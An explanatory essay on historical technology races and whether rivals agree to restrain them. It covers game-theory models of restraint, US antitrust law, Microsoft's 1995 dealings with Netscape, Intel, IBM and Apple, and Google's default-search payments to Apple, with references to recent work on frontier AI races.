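# Historical technology races and whether firms or states have agreed to restrain them

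## What a technology race is, and why rivals rarely agree to slow one

A technology race is a contest in which firms, laboratories or states hurry to develop a technology because being first, or not being last, brings a large advantage. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons after the Second. Firms have raced to sell the dominant operating system, search engine and smartphone. Companies in the United States and China now race to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

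Economists have modelled such contests since the 1970s, at first as patent races, in which several firms pay for research and only the first to finish gets the patent. Races do much good, since products arrive sooner and often cost less. But the rewards for finishing first also tempt rivals to take risks they would otherwise avoid, and some races give no rival an advantage. If two navies each double their fleets, their relative strength is unchanged, though both have paid for the ships.

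Rivals sometimes consider restraint, which means not developing, improving or using a technology when they could. Restraint is unilateral when one rival holds back whatever the others do, and coordinated when each holds back on condition that the others do too. Coordinated restraint is difficult because a party may defect, which means breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, while the others keep it. The others therefore need verification, a way to check that the party has not defected.

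### Territory, performance, pace and use

Rivals can limit a race in several ways. They can agree on territory, meaning who builds what, as when one firm keeps to one product or region and its competitor keeps to another. Antitrust lawyers call this market division. They can agree on performance, such as the size of a battleship or the power of an engine. They can agree on pace, for example by fixing a common launch date or declaring a moratorium, a temporary halt that usually lasts until stated conditions are met. Or they can restrict use but not development, as when states keep a weapon but promise not to use it first.

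Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. A firm that breaks a territorial agreement has to sell something in the territory, and its rival will usually notice soon. Anyone can buy an engine and test it, but a warship's true weight is harder to establish from outside. A limit on pace is probably the hardest to check, because the work takes place in laboratories and a rival may see nothing until a product appears. Breaches of a limit on use are often visible, at least where the use is public, but each party keeps the capability and can break its promise quickly.

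In practice, the limits overlap. A cap on performance removes most of the reason to rush to improve it, and a permanent moratorium on development is also a ban on use.

### Why platform markets race

Some markets reward speed far more than others, and platforms are the standard example. A platform is a product, such as an operating system, on which other firms build their own products. Platforms usually have network effects, which means that popularity itself makes them more valuable, as Katz and Shapiro (1994) observe in *Systems Competition and Network Effects*. Each user benefits when more people use the platform or build for it. Farrell and Klemperer (2001), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics, use operating systems as an example. Buyers may like using the same system as other people for its own sake, but they also want applications. Developers write applications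 for the system that has many buyers, so each group attracts the other.

The result is positive feedback, which economists call tipping. A product that looks likely to win attracts users, and those users help it win. Small events can change the outcome early on, but later neither chance nor a better rival can easily shift it. High-definition video discs are an example. According to Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance*, customers put off buying a player while Blu-ray and HD-DVD competed, because they did not want a machine that could not play the films they liked. The contest ended in early 2008, when one studio, Warner Bros., announced that it would stop releasing films on HD-DVD.

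*Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* estimates how much of a winner's dominance comes from tipping rather than from having the better product, using one generation of video game consoles. It compares the market concentration its model predicts with and without network effects, and finds that these effects raised concentration strongly. The estimate depends on the model's accuracy, because nobody can observe a console market in which games do not matter. Behaviour also pointed to tipping, as buyers tended to pick the console they expected to win and makers cut prices early to build up their base of users.

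Switching costs, the money and effort a buyer loses by changing supplier, then make the result harder to reverse. Alone, they don't necessarily produce a single winner. Farrell and Klemperer argue that they can even help smaller firms catch up, because a firm with many captive customers would rather charge them more than compete for new ones. Network effects make switching harder still, because a whole population of users would have to move together. Often only one of several incompatible networks survives, though a second can last if buyers' tastes differ enough.

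Firms in such a market compete more to win the whole market than to gain share within it, which makes delay risky. A cement maker that agrees to pause for a year loses about a year's sales, but a platform firm that pauses for a year at the start may lose the sales of every later year as well. Once the market has tipped, the winner has little reason to bargain and the loser has little to offer. Both sides might therefore want a truce only in the short period before the market tips, which is also when keeping one is most dangerous.

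A race can still benefit customers. Firms competing for dominance offer early users generous deals, and Farrell and Klemperer show that this can be efficient where users coordinate well, because the winner in effect gives users part of its future profit in advance. A truce would end those deals. Rivals could also lower the stakes by making their products compatible, but a firm that expects to win tends to prefer incompatibility.

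### The arithmetic of restraint

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of why rivals race even when both would prefer not to. Two rivals, A and B, each choose to restrain themselves or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to each rival.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

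If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise to hold back does not change the payoffs.

Repetition can help. Suppose the two play round after round, and each threatens to race for ever once it sees the other race. How much they care about the future now matters. Let *w* be the weight each puts on the next round compared with the present one, so that a point next round is worth *w* points today, a point in the round after that *w*², and so on. Restraint for ever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good when

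3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* ≥ 0.5.

Permanent racing is the harshest punishment in this game, because a player can always guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by racing. So below 0.5, no other threat would keep both sides restrained in every round.

If cheating goes unseen for two rounds, the cheater collects 5 twice before the punishment begins, and the condition becomes *w*² ≥ 0.5, or *w* ≥ about 0.71. With three hidden rounds the threshold is about 0.79, and with ten it is about 0.93. A fixed delay in detection also raises the threshold more when a technology moves fast, because more rounds fit within the delay.

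The weight depends on both the firm's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A firm that values next year at 0.9 of this year, and sees a 30% chance that the contest will be over by then, has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. It keeps the agreement if cheating is detected immediately, but cheats if detection is delayed by two rounds.

This calculation gives the cheater 5 points in every hidden round, which suits a cartel member selling on the side better than a laboratory with a secret project. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models competing AI firms whose internal advances stay invisible, and earn them nothing, until a deployment lag has passed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities still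 make it harder for the firms to sustain pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of advance without stopping it.

An agreement to hold back can unravel if both sides know when the race will end. Suppose round ten is the last. Neither side then has any future cooperation to lose, so both race. Both can foresee this in round nine, when restraint would earn no later reward, so they race then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. It requires each side to be sure that the other reasons the same way, and some doubt about that may sustain restraint until late in the game. But an agreement with an expiry date, or a technology with an obvious finishing line, still gives both sides a reason to consider abandoning restraint early.

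A winner-take-all contest undermines restraint in a similar way, even without a fixed end date. The threat of permanent racing deters cheating only if the cheated rival can still race. Suppose that one round of racing alone has a probability *p* of settling the contest for good, after which the winner collects 5 in every round. If the gamble fails, both sides race for ever and collect 1 each per round. Restraint now requires *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.5. If *p* is a quarter, the weight *w* must be at least about 0.67. If *p* is a half, it must be 1, which means caring about the remotest future exactly as much as the present. If *p* is higher still, no amount of patience is enough. Markets that tip to a single winner are dangerously close to this case, and so are weapons that might decide a war before the other side can respond.

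These four payoffs are wrong for some races. If racing endangers everybody, including the winner, there is less to gain from cheating. If this shared harm takes 3 points from each side whenever anyone races, a lone racer gets 2, less than the 3 from joint restraint, so neither side wants to cheat a rival it trusts. But a side that holds back while the other races now gets −3, compared with −2 if it races too, so a side that expects a race will still race. Game theorists call this a trust game. To cooperate, the rivals need reassurance about each other rather than the threat they need in the prisoner's dilemma.

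*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that two states racing towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant fields, could be in a trust game, in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states expect little harm from losing control of the technology, both race. As the harm they expect rises, the game can become one of trust, and when it is high enough each state pauses even if the other does not. If the winner's advantage is smaller, a joint pause becomes stable at a lower level of expected harm. The result depends on how bad the two governments believe a catastrophe would be, which nobody can measure, and the paper concedes that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present. Two of its seven authors work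 at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result for firms. Where the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if the others stopped, but when firms monitor one another imperfectly the outcome is a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others quit first.

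The table also shows the rivals as equals, which they seldom are. A freeze favours whoever is ahead. Under one set of conditions in Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader pauses while the laggard keeps racing for a chance to overtake. People seem to behave this way too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe choice. An agreement between unequal rivals therefore has to offer the weaker one something better than staying behind.

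### What the law forbids firms

Even if two firms solved all these problems, antitrust law might still prevent them from signing an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". According to the text on FindLaw, the maximum penalties are a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. Since almost any contract restrains trade a little, courts read the statute as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

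Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court condemns them without weighing their reasons or benefits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, puts price fixing, bid rigging and market division, including limits on territory, in this class. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) adds agreements to restrict output, which courts ordinarily treat the same way and which could include a joint delay of new products. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason. A court then weighs the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms and, according to the FTC, asks whether the agreement is reasonably necessary to achieve those benefits.

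The U.S. Supreme Court refused to count safety as a benefit of limiting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to give clients information that would let them compare prices before choosing an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that bidding on price would tempt engineers to do cheap and inferior work, making bridges and buildings dangerous. The trial court ruled against the society without considering whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it was right not to consider it.

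The Court's reasoning leaves little room for a safety pact. It held that under the rule of reason, courts consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Congress decides whether competition is good for a given industry, and it had already done so by passing the Sherman Act. The Court therefore called the society's defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also said it could not make an exception for dangerous products, because badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people, and an exception that wide would amount to repealing the statute.

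The ruling left room for some restraints. In a footnote, the Court accepted restraints on marketing that protect the public from a harmful product, provided they have no anticompetitive effect and are incidental to that purpose. Congress can also exempt an industry, as it had done for farm cooperatives and insurance. Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result, wanted to leave open whether the rule of reason might someday consider other benefits in the professions. Under the opinion, a seller who decides *independently* not to compete on price breaks no law. A firm in a race may likewise slow down on its own, but in the table that choice earns 0 if the rival races.

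Lawyers still read the case strictly. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a poll of antitrust experts, one respondent thought the case arguably bars any trade-off between competition and safety, and another recalled that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. That history is the best argument for the Court's strictness, since judges are poorly placed to tell a sincere safety pact from a cartel that uses safety as an excuse. But strictness exposes sincere pacts to the same legal risk as cartels. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the commitments, inspections and penalties needed to make one proposed pact hold would also prove that an agreement existed.

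The government also offers little reassurance. The FTC and Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them in 2026. The revision was still under way in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Even clear guidelines would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can bring their own cases.

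### What states lack

States face no antitrust law, so they may use a public treaty to divide territory, cap the size of weapons and set quotas for one another. The treaty can have exact definitions and resident inspectors, which a secret cartel cannot. But no court can enforce it. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no means of carrying out a judgment. The United Nations Security Council could help enforce a judgment, but any of its five permanent members, which include the states with the largest nuclear arsenals, can veto the attempt.

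A treaty between great powers must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it worth keeping as long as the others keep it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this standard, from Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties, to an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. The paper links the difficulty of deterring a breach to how long the other side can still respond. This is the problem of the hidden rounds again, because inspectors who find a violation after the violator has an unbeatable lead are too late.

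Firms cannot take a broken pact to court either, because a court will not enforce an illegal contract. But a legislature can impose the same limit on all of them by statute, so no firm needs to trust another's promise, whereas nobody has that authority over the great powers.

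## Microsoft's offers to divide the market in personal computers and browsers

The race to supply the personal computer's operating system began in earnest in 1981, when IBM released its first PC with MS-DOS, supplied by Microsoft, then a small firm. Compaq and other manufacturers then built clones, machines that ran the same programs as IBM's, and Microsoft licensed MS-DOS to them as well. IBM had to compete with the clones, while Microsoft earned money from both. Apple, the main alternative, sold its Mac OS only on its own computers, which cost more.

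Microsoft started shipping Windows in 1985, at first as a graphical layer on top of MS-DOS. IBM's rival system was OS/2, which had begun as a joint project with Microsoft. In late 1994 IBM released a version called OS/2 Warp, and spent tens of millions of dollars courting developers and trying to copy enough of Windows for OS/2 to run Windows programs. OS/2's market share peaked at about 10%, and in 1996 IBM stopped asking developers to write for it.

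The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in its *Findings of Fact* (1999), blamed IBM's failure on an "applications barrier to entry", a network effect in which buyers prefer the system with the most programs and developers write for the system with the most users. Windows then had more than 70,000 applications, Mac OS had about 12,000, and OS/2 had reached 2,500. A new system might have attracted plenty of users if enough developers had written for it together, but each waited for the others to take the risk. Rivals could not succeed by cloning Windows either, because Microsoft added functions faster than they could copy them. Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs, the descendants of IBM's design, had stayed at or above 90% for a decade. IBM itself calculated in 1995 that its PC business would lose 70% to 90% of its sales if it did not install Windows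 95.

The court made these findings in *United States v. Microsoft*, the antitrust case that the Justice Department and a group of states brought in 1998. Microsoft's attempts to talk other firms out of competing with it are unusually well documented, because the trial put on record sworn testimony from both sides of those talks and years of internal e-mail.

### A browser that might have reopened the race

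Microsoft already dominated the market for PC operating systems, but in 1995 it had a reason to bargain because web browsers threatened to make the operating system matter less. Programs use ready-made blocks of an operating system's code through application programming interfaces, or APIs. Netscape's Navigator, the first widely popular commercial web browser, went on sale in December 1994 with a few APIs of its own, and Netscape adapted it to more than fifteen operating systems. A program that relied only on Navigator's APIs would run on all of those systems. If enough such programs appeared, a buyer could choose a Mac or OS/2 without giving up the programs they wanted.

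That was still a distant prospect, since nobody could yet write a full word processor or spreadsheet on Navigator's APIs alone. But in late May 1995 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, warned the company's executives in a memorandum that Netscape meant to "commoditize the underlying operating system".

Netscape had sought a truce a few months earlier. In 1994 its chief executive, Jim Clark, e-mailed Microsoft to say that Netscape did not want to succeed at Microsoft's expense, and suggested that Microsoft might buy a stake in Netscape. According to the Minnesota Daily's *microsoft and netscape*, Clark added that nobody else at Netscape knew about the message. Microsoft declined. By the time Microsoft wanted a deal, Navigator was a success and Netscape had much more to lose by agreeing to one.

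### The meetings of June 1995

On 2 June, Microsoft executives met James Barksdale, who had replaced Clark, at the company's headquarters. The executives suggested that the Windows 95 version of Navigator should rely on the Internet functions in Windows and distinguish itself with "value-added" components on top. They did not mention that such components could never have become a platform. Barksdale replied that the browser was an important part of Netscape's business and that Windows would be its main market.

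Seven Microsoft employees, led by Daniel Rosen, visited Netscape on 21 June and met with the company for about four hours. Netscape wanted technical information, including certain APIs, so that Navigator would work well on Windows 95, which was due in two months. Microsoft wanted to know whether Netscape would build on Microsoft's Internet platform or offer a competing one.

Microsoft offered to leave Netscape the browser market for Mac OS, Unix and older versions of Windows, or else to license Netscape's code and sell a browser for those systems itself. It would also help Netscape write software, mainly for servers, the computers that supply data to others over a network. Netscape would become a "preferred" developer, with early access to the technical information it needed. In return, Netscape would put no rival platform on Windows 95. If it did, Microsoft would regard it as a competitor.

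Barksdale asked where the line would run between the platform, which Microsoft was reserving for itself, and the applications Netscape could still make, and who would decide. The visitors answered that Microsoft would absorb most of the current browser's functions into Windows, perhaps leaving Netscape a shell, the outer part that the user sees and clicks. Netscape would have the most freedom in specialised programs for businesses. This left Netscape very little room, but the visitors assured Barksdale that Microsoft drew the line in collaboration with its partners.

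These questions exposed the weakness of the proposal, which was that only Netscape's promise had a fixed meaning. Microsoft controlled Windows, so it could add another function in the next version and change the boundary between the two companies' markets without breaking its word. Policing the agreement would have been easy, because Microsoft would have noticed a rival platform as soon as Netscape offered it to developers. The division also favored Microsoft from the start. Barksdale later testified that everyone at the meeting expected Windows 95 to become the dominant operating system, which would leave Netscape with the shrinking part of the market. The court doubted that Netscape could have survived as an independent business on those terms.

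The meeting ended cordially but without a decision. Netscape agreed to adopt one minor Microsoft technology, Internet Shortcuts, and Rosen left optimistic. Thomas Reardon, another of the visitors, had seen the Netscape executives grow tense at any mention of absorbing the browser into Windows, and he expected the two firms to compete on almost everything. Gates sided with Reardon. In mid-July Rosen's superiors told him to drop the effort.

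Netscape's refusal soon delayed its browser for Windows 95. Netscape needed an API that let a browser set up a dial-up Internet connection, and a Microsoft employee had told Barksdale on 21 June that Netscape could have it immediately or in three months, depending on how the meeting ended. Netscape kept asking, but Microsoft didn't release the API until late October. As a result, Netscape's browser came out well after Windows 95 and missed most of the Christmas season.

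### Microsoft's own account

Rosen denied this in written testimony, calling the charge of market division "fiction, absurd and untrue", according to CBS News' *Microsoft Denies Netscape Claim*. He said he had proposed that Microsoft pay for the browsers Netscape had already written for other systems, and had hoped Netscape would keep making software, including a browser, to run on Windows 95. He also said it was Barksdale who had wanted to know where the line between the two companies lay. Rosen remembered no threats. Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen had recorded one in his typed notes, but Rosen thought Andreessen had been answering e-mail during the meeting.

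Rosen also testified that Barksdale, not Microsoft, had come up with the idea of giving the browser away and earning money from servers, according to CNNfn's *MSFT denies bully tactics* (1999). Tech Monitor reported that he denied Microsoft had withheld technical help. Microsoft's lawyer suggested to Barksdale that Netscape had held the meeting to create a record for the Justice Department. Microsoft had previously accused Netscape of fabricating the evidence, according to The Register's *MS modifies line on market splitting meeting with Netscape* (1998).

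The most damaging evidence against this account came from Rosen's colleagues, whose statements the U.S. Department of Justice collected in its proposed findings to the court. On 1 June 1995 Reardon circulated a list of working goals that included "move Netscape out of the Win32 Internet client area", meaning browsers for Windows 95. Reardon also passed on Rosen's advice that Microsoft must offer Netscape "some story" about how Netscape could slowly leave that business. Chris Jones, who spoke for Microsoft at the meeting, was asked under oath whether the team had discussed persuading Netscape not to compete, and answered "Absolutely". The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, cited testimony to that effect when he refused to dismiss the case, as The Irish Times reported in *Microsoft fails in bid to halt case*.

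Prosecutors choose e-mails that help their case, but Jackson had heard both sides and reached much the same view of what Microsoft wanted. He did not accept everything the government alleged. The Justice Department dismissed Rosen's story about licensing Netscape's code as an invention for the trial, but Jackson found that Microsoft had raised the idea. His account of the 21 June meeting also omits the threat to "crush" Netscape that Barksdale described and that Andreessen reported to the online service America Online (AOL) the next day. The substance of Microsoft's offer is much less in doubt than the tone of the meeting.

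### Intel gives way

While Microsoft was seeking a deal with Netscape, it was also putting pressure on Intel, which made the processors in most PCs. Intel had written Native Signal Processing (NSP), software that let its processors handle sound and video without a separate chip. NSP had its own APIs, and Intel was preparing versions for other operating systems, so NSP threatened Windows as Navigator did.

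In early July 1995 Gates met Intel's chief executive, Andrew Grove, and tried to persuade him "to basically not ship NSP". Microsoft promised to build NSP's functions into Windows sooner if Intel stopped promoting it. Microsoft also pressed the large PC makers, which Intel needed to get NSP to buyers, not to install the software as long as it offered APIs. By the end of July Intel had agreed to stop promoting NSP.

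On 2 August Gates went further and told Grove that Intel could not count on Microsoft to support its next generation of processors while Intel was developing software that competed with Windows as a platform. A processor that worked badly with Windows would have been very hard to sell, and Intel agreed to stop developing that software too.

Microsoft could also check whether Intel complied, because PC makers bought from both firms and would see any new software Intel wanted to put on their machines. In October Gates told colleagues that Intel believed it was keeping its part of the bargain, and asked them to let him know if it was not.

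Because of this agreement, Windows users at the end of 1998 still lacked important capabilities that Intel had been ready to offer in 1995.

### IBM refuses and Apple does both

IBM's PC division depended on Windows, while its software division sold a competing operating system, OS/2. In 1994 Microsoft offered the PC division $8 off each copy of Windows 95, worth $40 million to $48 million a year, if it advertised no other operating system on its PCs, adopted Windows 95 for its own staff, and shipped it on at least half its machines soon after release. IBM could hardly have sold OS/2 to anyone else under those terms. It refused the offer and promoted its own software harder.

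The dispute widened in 1995, when IBM bought the software maker Lotus and announced that it would put SmartSuite, Lotus's competitor to Microsoft Office, on its PCs. Three days after the announcement, Microsoft broke off talks on IBM's licence for Windows 95, saying it wanted to finish an audit of past royalties first. A Microsoft executive then offered to settle the audit for less if IBM made a concession, such as keeping SmartSuite off its PCs for six months to a year. IBM refused again. It got its licence fifteen minutes before the Windows 95 launch event, too late to share in the first surge of sales, and paid $31 million to settle the audit. IBM later estimated that it had lost seven to ten large accounts, worth about $180 million, because of the dispute.

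Apple gave in to Microsoft in 1997 but refused it on another occasion. In 1997 Apple's business was declining steeply, and 90% of Mac users who had an office suite used Microsoft's Mac Office. Many people would have taken the end of Mac Office as a sign that Apple was finished. Gates called Apple's chief executive to ask how they should announce Mac Office's cancellation. Within a month, Apple had agreed to make Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, the default on its computers, and Microsoft had agreed to keep updating Mac Office for at least five years.

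Microsoft was also trying to persuade Apple to stop making a Windows version of QuickTime, its software for playing sound and video. It offered to stay out of the market for authoring tools, the programs for creating such material, and threatened to enter that market with all its resources if Apple refused. In June 1998 it offered more, such as showing the QuickTime logo in Microsoft's player. Steve Jobs, then running Apple, turned the offer down a few weeks later. The earlier deal may help explain why, since Microsoft had promised five years of Mac Office and could no longer easily threaten to withdraw it.

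In July 1997 RealNetworks, the leading maker of software for streaming sound and video, signed an agreement under which Microsoft would invest in it and distribute its player. The Microsoft executive who signed believed that RealNetworks would in return build on Microsoft's streaming technology. A few days later RealNetworks announced that it would keep developing its own. The two sides apparently never agreed on what RealNetworks had promised, so it is hard to call this defection.

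| Firm | What Microsoft wanted it to give up | Microsoft's main leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape, 1995 | A platform on Windows 95 | Technical information | Refused |
| Intel, 1995 | NSP and other platform software | Support for new processors; influence over PC makers | Gave way |
| IBM, 1994–97 | Promotion of OS/2, later SmartSuite | Price and timing of Windows licences | Refused |
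| Apple, 1997 | Navigator as the standard Mac browser | Mac Office | Gave way |
| Apple, 1998 | QuickTime playback on Windows | Threat to compete in authoring tools | Refused |
| RealNetworks, 1997 | Its own basic streaming software | Investment and distribution | Signed, then kept competing |

The firms that gave in to Microsoft could not easily do without it, and it did not ask them to give up anything central to their business. Intel wrote NSP to sell more processors, so it had little reason to risk processor sales to keep the software. Apple did not make Navigator. Netscape, by contrast, would have had to give up the product on which it was building the company. IBM is the hardest case to explain, because Microsoft had great power over its PC division, but IBM also had a software business to protect and was large enough to withstand Microsoft's retaliation.

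Microsoft wanted the other firm to stop competing and planned to supply the same functions itself, so it was not offering joint restraint in the prisoner's dilemma sense. It backed its offers with rewards and threats from a market it already controlled, which two equal rivals could not have done.

No one in this race proposed slowing it down for safety. The closest thing was Microsoft's complaint that Intel had not tested NSP enough and that NSP might cause trouble on Windows 95. The court found these worries genuine, but it also found that Intel could have dealt with them and that Microsoft would not have pressed Intel so hard without its deeper fear for Windows. The judge could separate the technical concern from the commercial motive only because he had years of Microsoft's correspondence.

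### What the courts decided

Because Netscape refused the June proposal, the two firms had no agreement that a court could condemn as market division. The government instead treated the proposal as part of an attempt to monopolise browsers under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which also covers what one firm does alone. Jackson agreed, holding that acceptance would have given Microsoft a second monopoly at once and that the offer itself created a dangerous probability of that result. In June 2000 he ordered Microsoft to split into an operating systems business and an applications business.

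A year later, in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reversed the part of this judgment that found Microsoft liable for attempted monopolisation, because the government had not properly defined a browser market or shown that significant barriers protected it. The court called Jackson's prediction of what would have happened if Netscape had accepted the proposal "far too speculative". It also observed that the evidence showed no more reluctance to switch browsers than to switch brands of cereal. Attempted monopolisation requires anticompetitive conduct, an intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. The court stopped once it found the probability unproven, so its ruling did not make the proposal lawful.

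The appeals court upheld the central charge, that Microsoft had used illegal means to keep its monopoly in operating systems. Those means included the 1997 deal with Apple and a later round of threats to Intel. Intel had been helping Sun Microsystems with Java, a technology for writing programs that run on any operating system. Intel stopped in 1997, after Gates offered to drop support for a technology from AMD, a competing processor maker, if Intel backed away from Java. The court rejected Microsoft's description of its messages to Intel as "advice".

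Microsoft argued that nobody had proved that Navigator or Java would have challenged Windows. The judges replied that the government only had to show that both were plausible threats at the time, and that shutting out such threats could reasonably help to preserve a monopoly. They reasoned that a stricter test would encourage monopolists to act before a rival had proved itself. Microsoft's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that a firm founded in 1994 could be "a potentially lethal competitor to Windows" by mid-1995.

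The appeals court overturned the break-up order, which Jackson had issued without a hearing on the disputed facts. It also removed him from the case because he had given reporters secret interviews during the trial. Another judge was to reconsider the charge that Microsoft had illegally tied its browser to Windows. The court found no evidence of actual bias, however, and let Jackson's findings of fact stand.

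By then the browser race was over. Microsoft had increased the staff working on Internet Explorer from five or six people in early 1995 to more than a thousand in 1999, and gave the browser away. By late 1997, as many reviewers preferred Internet Explorer as preferred Navigator. Microsoft (1999) credited its success to better technology and lower prices, and noted that Netscape was still distributing 160 million copies of its software a year. AOL absorbed Netscape in 1999. In 2001 the government settled with Microsoft without breaking up the company. *Microsoft warns Netscape in prelude to the 'browser war' of 1995-98*, from The 1995 Blog, points out that the settlement came far too late to help Netscape. The appeals judges had acknowledged the problem of delay, remarking that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

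## Payments, hiring pacts and a legal truce in search and smartphones

Netscape turned down Microsoft's offer to divide the browser market in 1995, but rivals did reach agreements in the next two platform races, over search engines and smartphones. Google paid Apple to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, which gave Apple a reason not to build its own. Apple, Google and four other firms agreed in pairs not to recruit one another's engineers. For about five years, Microsoft and Google stopped suing each other and complaining about each other to regulators. These agreements kept a possible rival out or made competing cheaper, but none of them limited how fast anyone could develop a product.

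### How search and smartphones tipped

When two Stanford students founded Google in 1998, Yahoo already had hundreds of millions of users, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). By 2009 Google handled 80% of American searches. That year Yahoo agreed to replace its own search results with those of Microsoft's new search engine, Bing, and the two firms pooled their user data, mainly to compete with Google. Bing's share still never passed 12%, though Microsoft has spent nearly $100 billion on search over two decades. By 2020 Google had 89% of searches, and about 95% on phones.

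The search market tends towards one dominant firm for a different reason from the operating system market, since people care little which search engine others use. The Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024) summarises the feedback loop that the court described. Queries and clicks show which results people find useful, so a search engine with more users can produce better results. Better results attract more users and advertisers, and advertising revenue pays for further growth.

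Google disputed how much the extra data was worth. One of its expert witnesses ran an experiment suggesting that Google's search results would be about as good if it had only as much data as Bing. The judge, Amit Mehta, was sceptical, because Google had never used this finding to cut the cost of storing the data. He also thought the experiment could not account for the years in which Google's engineers had used the data to try out new ideas.

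Users' habits also protect the leading search engine. In 2015 Google researchers secretly switched the search engine on 26 people's iPhones to Bing, and 12 of them did not notice. About half of all American searches go through a browser or search box where Google has paid to be the default.

The smartphone race began with more competitors. In 2007 Nokia's Symbian ran on more than 60% of new smartphones, and BlackBerry, from the Canadian firm Research In Motion, was popular with businesses. Apple released the iPhone that year and opened its App Store in 2008. The first phone with Google's Android, which any manufacturer could adapt and install for free, went on sale a few months later. Developers moved to the two newer systems, and buyers followed.

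Microsoft started again with Windows Phone in 2010, and Nokia gave up Symbian for it in 2011. But too few developers wrote apps for Windows Phone, so the applications barrier that had protected Windows now held Microsoft back. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion on the purchase a year later. By the end of 2016, Android and Apple's iOS ran on more than 99% of new smartphones sold.

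Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that without Google's app store an Android phone "is a brick". Microsoft had to install Google's search box and Chrome browser on its own Android phone, the Duo, to get that store.

### What Google pays Apple for

Google pays Apple a share of its revenue from advertisements shown with searches in Safari, Apple's browser. Queries typed into Safari's address bar go to Google unless the user has changed the setting. Google shows advertisements beside the results, charges the advertiser when the user clicks on one, and passes a percentage to Apple. The court blacked out the percentage, but one of Google's expert witnesses accidentally revealed at the trial that it was 36%.

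Google's arrangement with Apple started in 2002 as a free licence that still allowed Apple to use other search engines. Around 2005 Google worried that Yahoo might replace it, and offered Apple half of the revenue, plus $10 million, to make Google the default. Apple had not asked for a share. In 2009 and 2012 Apple asked to be free to use other engines while still collecting its share on searches that went to Google, but Google refused both times.

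By 2022 Google's payment to Apple to be the default search engine on Apple devices had reached about $20 billion, nearly double the 2020 figure and roughly twice what Google paid all its other distribution partners combined. The 2020 payment equaled 17.5% of Apple's operating profit. Google projected that year that without the default it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones and iPads, and between $28.2 billion and $32.7 billion in net revenue.

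Apple was one of the few firms that could have built a competing search engine. In 2018 it hired John Giannandrea, the former head of Google Search, and under him Apple built its own index of the web. Apple estimated that running a full search engine would cost $6 billion a year on top of what it already spent on search technology. Google's 2020 estimate of Apple's costs was higher. Google calculated that Apple would have to spend $10 billion to start and $4 billion a year after that on computing infrastructure, even if Apple needed only half as much as Google had. Engineers and product managers would cost another $7 billion a year, even if Apple spent only a third of what Google did on them.

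Apple would also lose Google's payments if it launched its own search engine. In 2018 it calculated that the switch would cost it more than $12 billion in revenue over the first five years, even if the new engine kept 80% of searches.

A dominant firm can usually afford to pay a potential rival more than the rival would earn by competing. Suppose Google earns 100 from search on Apple's devices if Apple stays out of the market. If Apple enters, competition for advertisers lowers prices, and Google earns 40 and Apple 30. Entry would cost Google 60 but earn Apple only 30, so any payment between 30 and 60 leaves both better off. Together they have 100 to share instead of 70, and much of the difference comes from advertisers, who pay more than they would if the firms competed. Mehta found that Google charged more for text advertisements than it could have in a competitive market.

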